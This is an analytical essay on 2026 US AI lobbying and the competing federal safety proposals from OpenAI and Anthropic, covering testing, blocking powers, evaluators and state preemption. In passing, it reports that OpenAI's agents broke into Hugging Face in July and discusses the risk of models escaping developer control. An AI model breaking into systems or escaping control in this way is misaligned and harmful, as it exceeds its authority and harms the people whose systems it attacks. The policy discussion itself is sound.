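Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic's total was already more than it had spent in all of 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported. OpenAI's was nearly double its total for the first half of 2025. By the end of September, Anthropic had spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.8 million.

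The older companies spent much more on lobbying. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), almost the same as the $5.8 million it spent in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13.1 million in 2025, and Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026. Both companies also lobby on subjects such as privacy, trade and online safety, so these totals are a poor measure of how much they spent on AI.

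The disclosures list the subjects each company lobbied on as well as the amount it spent. Infobae reports that Anthropic lobbied in the third quarter on the AI provisions of a child safety bill, export controls, and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. But the lists don't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

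Supporters and opponents of AI regulation have both spent heavily. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future, and Anthropic has spent more than OpenAI on federal lobbying. These figures don't support the complaint by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, reported by Infobae, that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. The complaint is fairer if he meant the largest technology companies, whose lobbying budgets are several times Anthropic's.

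Spending totals can also leave out the most important meetings. Semafor reported that in early June 2026 Altman went to Capitol Hill himself to promote OpenAI's plan for federal oversight. He met the Republican Speaker of the House, the Democratic leaders of both chambers and Senator Bernie Sanders. Such a visit costs very little, and few of OpenAI's competitors could get the same appointments.

### The congressional aides' trip to Austin

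In May 2026, the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, took a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas. Over three days they went on tours, attended dinners and heard from executives at companies including Dell, Google and Nvidia, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). The aides included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI. The institute's parent organization, the Information Technology Industry Council, was lobbying for a federal framework that would override state laws and limit developers' liability.

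Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft of the Great American AI Act, which the council praised. The draft was 269 pages long, so most of it must predate the trip, even if the timing looks suspicious. It also made audits compulsory, although the council preferred voluntary standards.

The trip is better evidence of access. Aides who draft technical legislation need to learn from somebody, and on this trip they learned from companies with a stake in the bill. But those companies weren't their only influence. One traveller was the legislative director for Representative Valerie Foushee. In March a Public First committee had spent more than $1.6 million helping her win her primary, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

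### What experts said about industry influence

Policy experts were describing this kind of influence before the AI super PACs existed. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts at European and British think tanks. The researchers asked which channels industry was using to influence American AI policy. The most common answers were:

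- agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss (15 interviews)
- advocacy, such as lobbying and taking part in consultations (13)
- influence over academic research (10)
- managing the information that policymakers receive (9)
- the high status of AI companies and their leaders among policymakers (7)
- influence over the media (7).

Donations were not among the experts' most common answers. That may be because the large AI campaign committees did not yet exist, but it also suggests that a count of political spending would miss much of what they thought important. For example, a company could set the agenda while spending almost nothing, by publishing a safety framework and then proposing it as the model for a law.

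Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried that capture would lead to rules that were too weak, or to none, rather than to heavy rules that kept out competitors. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, such as Andreessen Horowitz.

The study usefully describes how influence works, but it is weak evidence of motive. The sample was small and chosen partly for convenience, and the researchers contacted nobody who currently worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They also showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered most, so some may have named one they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The number of people who named a channel doesn't measure how well it works.

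The interviewees thought companies had incentives such as profit, a good image and light regulation, but these were outsiders' opinions. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they do not require proof of intent, so a finding of capture by their definition would not show a company's motive.

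## Why did Anthropic and OpenAI ask for more than transparency in 2026?

In 2026 both companies argued that AI had become dangerous enough to justify duties beyond disclosure. In June OpenAI asked Congress to require federal testing of the most capable models, though it did not want the testers to be able to stop a release. The same month, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models, and by November Amodei wanted that power to cover models still in training. The details of such proposals matter because a company can ask for a strong power and then define it so narrowly that nobody could use it.

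### Audits in Illinois and federal testing

Illinois took the first step beyond disclosure with SB 315, which added independent audits to duties like those California had created. In his June essay, Amodei lists SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. But the audit requirement was a change from Anthropic's own July 2025 proposal, which had included no outside check on what companies said about themselves.

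On 2 June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress base a federal framework on the three state laws, including Illinois's. Zvi summarises the framework as requiring developers to assess and reduce severe risks, publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits, protect whistleblowers, secure their model weights and report critical incidents.

The blueprint's new element was compulsory federal evaluation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, would test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". CAISI would also give urgent attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Because much of that happens inside companies, CAISI would develop standards for independent assessments to keep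 policymakers informed about it.

In the earlier cyberattack example, CAISI would find that the model helps intruders and might recommend that the developer restrict access to it, but the developer could release it anyway. The blueprint called for "meaningful accountability mechanisms" if a company neglected its safety obligations, but did not make clear what should happen when testing showed that a model was too dangerous to release. Zvi thinks a sufficiently alarming result would lead the government to act and companies to cooperate, even without any formal power. That may be true when the danger is obvious, but the company would still decide the doubtful cases.

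The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint's main duties depend on earlier steps it does not spell out. For example, an agency can't compare companies' results until it has decided which tests they should all run.

OpenAI's blueprint came out in the same week as President Trump's executive order on testing frontier models. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the order put the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, in charge of evaluating the risks, but OpenAI preferred CAISI. OpenAI's plan would also have made participation compulsory, whereas it was voluntary under the order.

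OpenAI's plan could still have left companies freer than a voluntary, classified process would. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Zvi quotes, thought that testing by a civilian agency, mostly in the open, would not become a licensing regime, but that a classified process might become one in practice. A company that disliked approval regimes could therefore have preferred a compulsory test with clear limits to a voluntary one that intelligence officials ran in secret.

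### Anthropic's options for stopping a model

Anthropic published its own proposals on 10 June. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with compulsory testing and government power to block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the company's ideas went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington.

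Anthropic set out its proposal in the Advanced AI Framework, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The framework focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

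A covered developer would publish a risk report every six months, in addition to a safety framework and system cards. The report should let an outsider follow most of the company's reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about risk to someone with full access. An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted report, access to the most capable models and answers to relevant questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main claims.

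Anthropic had changed several of its positions since its 2024 letter on SB 1047. It had asked California to leave contractors out of the whistleblower protections, drop the proposed state agency, and limit action before any harm occurred. Its 2026 framework includes contractors in those protections, relies on a government agency, and would allow action against a risky model before anyone was hurt. It also proposes penalties that rise with a company's global revenue.

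The framework is less definite about blocking releases than Amodei's essay is. It says that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers policymakers several options and allows them to start with a lighter one. In the strongest version, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy more models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Legislators could instead require the agency to sue for these remedies.

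They could also prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency would then need to show that a required report was missing, that the outside evaluation was inadequate, or that the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. If the developer and a competent evaluator both considered a model safe, officials who disagreed could do nothing. Much would therefore depend on who chose the evaluator. Anthropic recognised that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

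The framework's definition of a critical safety incident also had a gap, because it included loss of control only if someone died or was injured. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, this definition would not clearly have required the company to report the attack. The definition was broader than SB 53's on theft of a model's weights. It included any theft, whereas SB 53 counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

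### The October draft

By September, others in Washington were considering strong measures. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

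Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

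The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

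*Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, says in its headline that the bill "only kicks in" if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are on the line. That threshold applies to the government's blocking power, but not to the duties to test and publish. It also concerns a risk of harm, so the government could use the power before anyone had died.

The threshold is still high. In the earlier example, a model that helped criminals break into one hospital's network would probably fall below it, while a model that could help them attack hundreds of hospitals at once might exceed it. Baker Botts notes that the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion. The Commerce Department could have used such an incident as evidence of a greater danger to come, but a judge would have had to agree.

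Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who had criticised the June draft of the Great American AI Act, considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would indeed have given the Commerce Department less power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act's July version would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by provisional order, while Anthropic's draft would have required the department to persuade a judge first.

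The draft was also weaker than the strongest option in Anthropic's June framework, which would have let an agency prohibit deployments itself. One innocent explanation is that Anthropic wanted a bill that a Republican Congress might pass. But the Senate negotiators were already discussing a blocking power and a duty of care, so the company was no longer asking for more than legislators were willing to consider.

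### Amodei's five rules

Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up to a September essay on slowing AI development, proposed five principles for legislation. The main change was that they applied to models inside a company as well as those it sold.

Under the first principle, a developer would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive information with evaluators or regulators. The second principle would require testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports Amodei's view that the government should be able to use "a well-defined administrative process" to block any release, internal training or internal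 use that posed an unacceptable risk.

The third principle would place evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the same access as an employee. They could work for the government or for licensed private organisations. Hot Air reports that Amodei modelled the idea on bank supervision. An evaluator who sees a company's daily work can notice when it hasn't run a test, which an outsider reading a finished report may miss.

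#### A speed limit on self-improvement

The fourth principle is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Amodei wanted to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for work on safety and security.

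Suppose a developer would need 120 days to build its next model with help from its newest one, which makes research twice as fast as the older model does. If the developer had to wait 60 days to use the newest model, its researchers would do only 30 days' worth of the work in that time. They would finish after 150 days, 30 days later than without the wait. A 90-day wait would delay them by 45 days.

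If the newest model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days, provided that the work takes longer than the wait. A 60-day wait therefore delays the next model by about 5 days when *s* is 1.1 and by 54 days when *s* is 10. The rule would have little effect while AI gave researchers modest help, but a much larger one as AI took over the work. It would also limit how fast AI could build new models without people. If every model had to wait 60 days before helping to build its successor, there could be about six rounds a year, or four with a 90-day wait.

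#### Pacing the frontier

The fifth principle would link AI progress to progress in safeguards. According to Hot Air's summary, an agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements. The agency would block the training or use of models that passed a threshold without meeting its requirements. Amodei preferred this to a limit on computing power. Unlike the October draft, it would not require an imminent risk.

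In the earlier example, the agency might decide that a model able to help with intrusions needs strong monitoring and tightly restricted access. If the developer had neither, the agency could stop the developer from using the model, even if no disaster was imminent. That power would be closer to the aircraft-style approval regime described at the start than anything Anthropic had supported in 2025.

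| | OpenAI's blueprint (2 June) | Anthropic's framework (10 June) | Anthropic's draft bill (reported in October) | Amodei's principles (30 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Compulsory evaluation by CAISI | Developers test for four kinds of risk | Developers test for serious risks | Compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations |
| **Outside checks** | Independent audits | An independent evaluator publishes a review | Registered evaluators review each developer | Evaluators work inside each company |
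| **Power to block a model** | None; CAISI recommends safeguards | Several options, including agency orders and lawsuits | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, under a defined administrative process |
| **Internal use** | Independent assessments of progress towards self-improvement | Risk reports include substantially riskier internal models | The power to halt a model covers its use as well as its release | Risk assessments, a waiting period and a power to block training and use |
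| **Liability** | No blanket safe harbours | Compliance gives no immunity | Baker Botts reports no change | Compliance gives no protection |
| **State law** | Overrides state laws on the same frontier risks | Narrow override, and only for a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Mainly a federal floor |

### Could states still go further?

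Both companies rejected the kind of bargain OpenAI had backed in Illinois that spring, which offered protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure. OpenAI ruled out blanket safe harbours in its blueprint, and Anthropic said in its June framework that compliance should create neither immunity nor a presumption against liability. In November, Amodei said companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

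Anthropic and OpenAI differed more on state law. OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks, in exchange for the federal framework. Zvi reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode liked much of the blueprint but was very wary of overriding state laws.

In its June framework, Anthropic said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Even then, the override should cover only specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. A strong enough federal law could therefore have stopped states from going further on those subjects.

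The October draft would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It is doubtful that the draft was strong enough to justify this by Anthropic's own June standard. Unlike the framework's strongest option, the draft did not let an agency act without a judge. Anthropic could answer that it had also presented court enforcement as acceptable. Even so, a state that wanted tougher audits would have lost the power to require them.

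In November, Amodei no longer asked for that. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's statement that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Those two qualifications leave room for some federal override. Still, on the most natural reading, a state could have kept a stricter audit law under the November principles but not under the October draft.

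Trahan had proposed a federal floor for the FRONTIER Act eleven days earlier, after the Democrats won control of Congress. Amodei may have changed his mind on principle or because he saw that a broader override had little chance in the new Congress, and the dates fit either explanation.

### The reasons the companies gave

Amodei's main argument in June was that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier AI posed real cyber risks to banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon. He had told Newsom in 2024 that detailed rules might make sense in two or three years, so asking for them about two years later was at least consistent with what he had said.

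The argument from uncertainty had rested on how little was known about the dangers and how immature the methods of testing for them were. The dangers had become easier to see, but the methods were still immature. In its June framework, Anthropic described the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as "young" and acknowledged that a mature system of independent evaluators did not yet exist. The company now argued that the danger was too great to wait for better tests, and it wanted rules that an agency could revise.

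The main evidence for this came from Anthropic's own product, so critics could accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing, as Axios predicted in June. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that the danger was real, because another company's models carried it out, which embarrassed that company.

The attack happened in July, so it cannot explain the proposals both companies made in June. It is more relevant to OpenAI's requests for a stronger SB 53 in August and for mandatory national rules in September. By then OpenAI was already paying for tighter security, so it also had a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

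In September, Amodei (2026) gave a further reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing very rapidly since roughly the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. By November he was also stressing competition. He argued that even if most companies were careful, one careless company could put the public at risk, so nobody should regard self-regulation as a complete solution.

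Anthropic's own waiting period illustrates this last argument. The company said it would wait 14 days after training a model before using it in research on more capable ones. Infocom, a Greek technology site, points out that this is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted in law. In the worked example, a 14-day wait would delay Anthropic by 7 days, compared with 30 to 45 days under the law he wanted. A company that fears losing ground would probably accept a longer delay only if its rivals had to accept it too.

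### Were there other reasons?

#### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The federal government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, which gave the company a reason to want limits on the government's power. The October draft would have set such limits. It would have left only the Commerce Department, among federal agencies, able to try to halt a model, and the department would have needed a judge's approval to do so.

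That explains how the draft distributed power, but not very well why Anthropic asked for a blocking power. A company that only wanted protection could have asked Congress to forbid suspensions without a court order and left out the evaluators, the reports and the incident rules. Anthropic had also raised the problem of abuse in its June proposals. Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism, and the framework said that no developer should gain or suffer for reasons unrelated to its models.

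The November principles fit the explanation less well than the draft does. Amodei still wanted to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but he asked for an administrative process, in which the government can act without first going to a judge. He also wanted to extend the government's power to training, where the government could do Anthropic more damage.

Fear of arbitrary government is a public-interest reason as well as a selfish one. An administration that could suspend models freely might punish a company for its politics and spare a more dangerous competitor. But courts take time, and a dangerous model could spread before a judge ruled. The June framework suggested allowing temporary remedies in emergencies, which would partly address this problem.

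#### State laws

Companies that already faced audits in Illinois had less to lose from national ones. This explanation fits OpenAI's blueprint well, because the blueprint would have combined duties that states were creating anyway into a single federal set, and then replaced the state versions. OpenAI described its aim similarly, saying the framework would build on the consensus in state law.

State laws do not explain everything the two companies asked for. OpenAI proposed compulsory testing of models by CAISI, a job no state could have given to a federal agency. Anthropic went further than the states by asking Congress for a power to block models, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains.

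#### Public pressure

Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that voters had sent a message in the November midterms that they were "unhappy about AI". She expected Democrats to regulate more actively than Republicans. Amodei published his five principles weeks after the election, before the new Congress met. If strict legislation was coming anyway, a company would gain by proposing a version it could accept.

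Public pressure may have affected the timing of the November essay and its position on state law, but it is a weaker explanation of the June framework. Anthropic asked for a blocking power five months before the election, when, according to Axios, nobody in Washington was seriously considering anything so strong. Public pressure probably matters more for OpenAI's requests in August and September, which followed a public embarrassment and came while officials were asking questions about the attack.

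#### Was it a cheap request?

A company can safely ask for a law it doesn't expect to pass. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, and that a bill would need enough votes to override it. If Cohen is right, Amodei risked little by proposing strict rules in November.

Anthropic adopted some measures without waiting for Congress. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed more than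 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

These steps make the request more credible, but it is hard to say how much. A commentator quoted by Hot Air suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the company's internal plans. Investors do not seem to have treated the delay as a disaster. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that shares in the company, which had joined the Nasdaq less than two weeks earlier, were trading about 8 per cent higher that day. AI shares had been fluctuating for other reasons, so the rise is only weak evidence of what the delay cost Anthropic.

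### Critics on both sides

Some people who want stronger rules thought Amodei had still asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts expected his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies could build it safely.

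Zvi supported the November principles on liability and state law but doubted the testing rules would have enough force. He noted that the major companies already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also thought a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without being candid, and gave the example of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic keeps separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

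The same difficulty arises with embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised them in September, but by Zvi's account neither was giving evaluators all the access an employee has, partly to protect its intellectual property. If a company that proposed the rule finds it hard to follow voluntarily, legislators would have to specify how much access evaluators must get, or each company would decide for itself.

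The largest gap in the earlier proposals was companies' internal use of models. OpenAI's blueprint proposed assessing self-improvement but included no way to stop it, and Anthropic's June framework was mainly about blocking deployment. Under either, a company could have used a dangerous model for months to speed up its own research before releasing anything. The November principles addressed this directly, though they would require an agency to judge a model that almost nobody outside the company had seen.

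Opponents of regulation objected that the proposals were too strict. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's ideas had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks's complaint about a "DMV for AI", reported by Kahn (2026) in August, applies more directly to the November principles than to anything Anthropic supported in 2025.

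Hot Air quotes a critic who objects to the compute threshold. The critic says that bill text Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while current ones use about 10^27. The rules could then reach models trained with 1 per cent of the computing power used at the frontier. This would be a serious flaw in a law based on compute alone, but the June framework covers only companies that also have large revenue or spending. It would exempt a start-up with little money but still cover a rich company well behind the leaders. Anthropic also suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, because dangerous models may come to need less computing power.

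Hot Air also argues that the outside evaluators would come from organisations close to Anthropic, since few other people have the necessary expertise. The June framework would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer or a major conflict of interest, and it suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund. Those rules would help with direct payments but would do less about evaluators who sincerely share Anthropic's view of the risks. A legislature that wanted a wider range of opinion would have to fund other groups or build up the government's own staff.

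Hot Air points out that American law would not bind Chinese developers, and that one of their models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. To deal with Chinese competition, Amodei proposed combining slower development at home with strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on remote access to data centres from China, and better protection against theft and copying. He asked Congress to pass three bills on chips for this purpose. If the Chinese models are that close, the United States could lose its lead by delaying even a few months. But the controls could slow Chinese developers too if they depend heavily on American chips and copied outputs.

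The White House gave Amodei little encouragement. Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. Infocom reports that he had cited competition with China to argue for lighter rules and warned that strict rules could slow American progress. In September, his administration had preferred the voluntary White House Accord.

Google, Meta and xAI signed that Accord, so they had accepted outside evaluation in principle, but without a legal duty to undergo it or a government power to block their models. Common Dreams describes Amodei's November plan as more detailed and more explicit about limits than the plans from Google, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI, and does not mention one from Meta.
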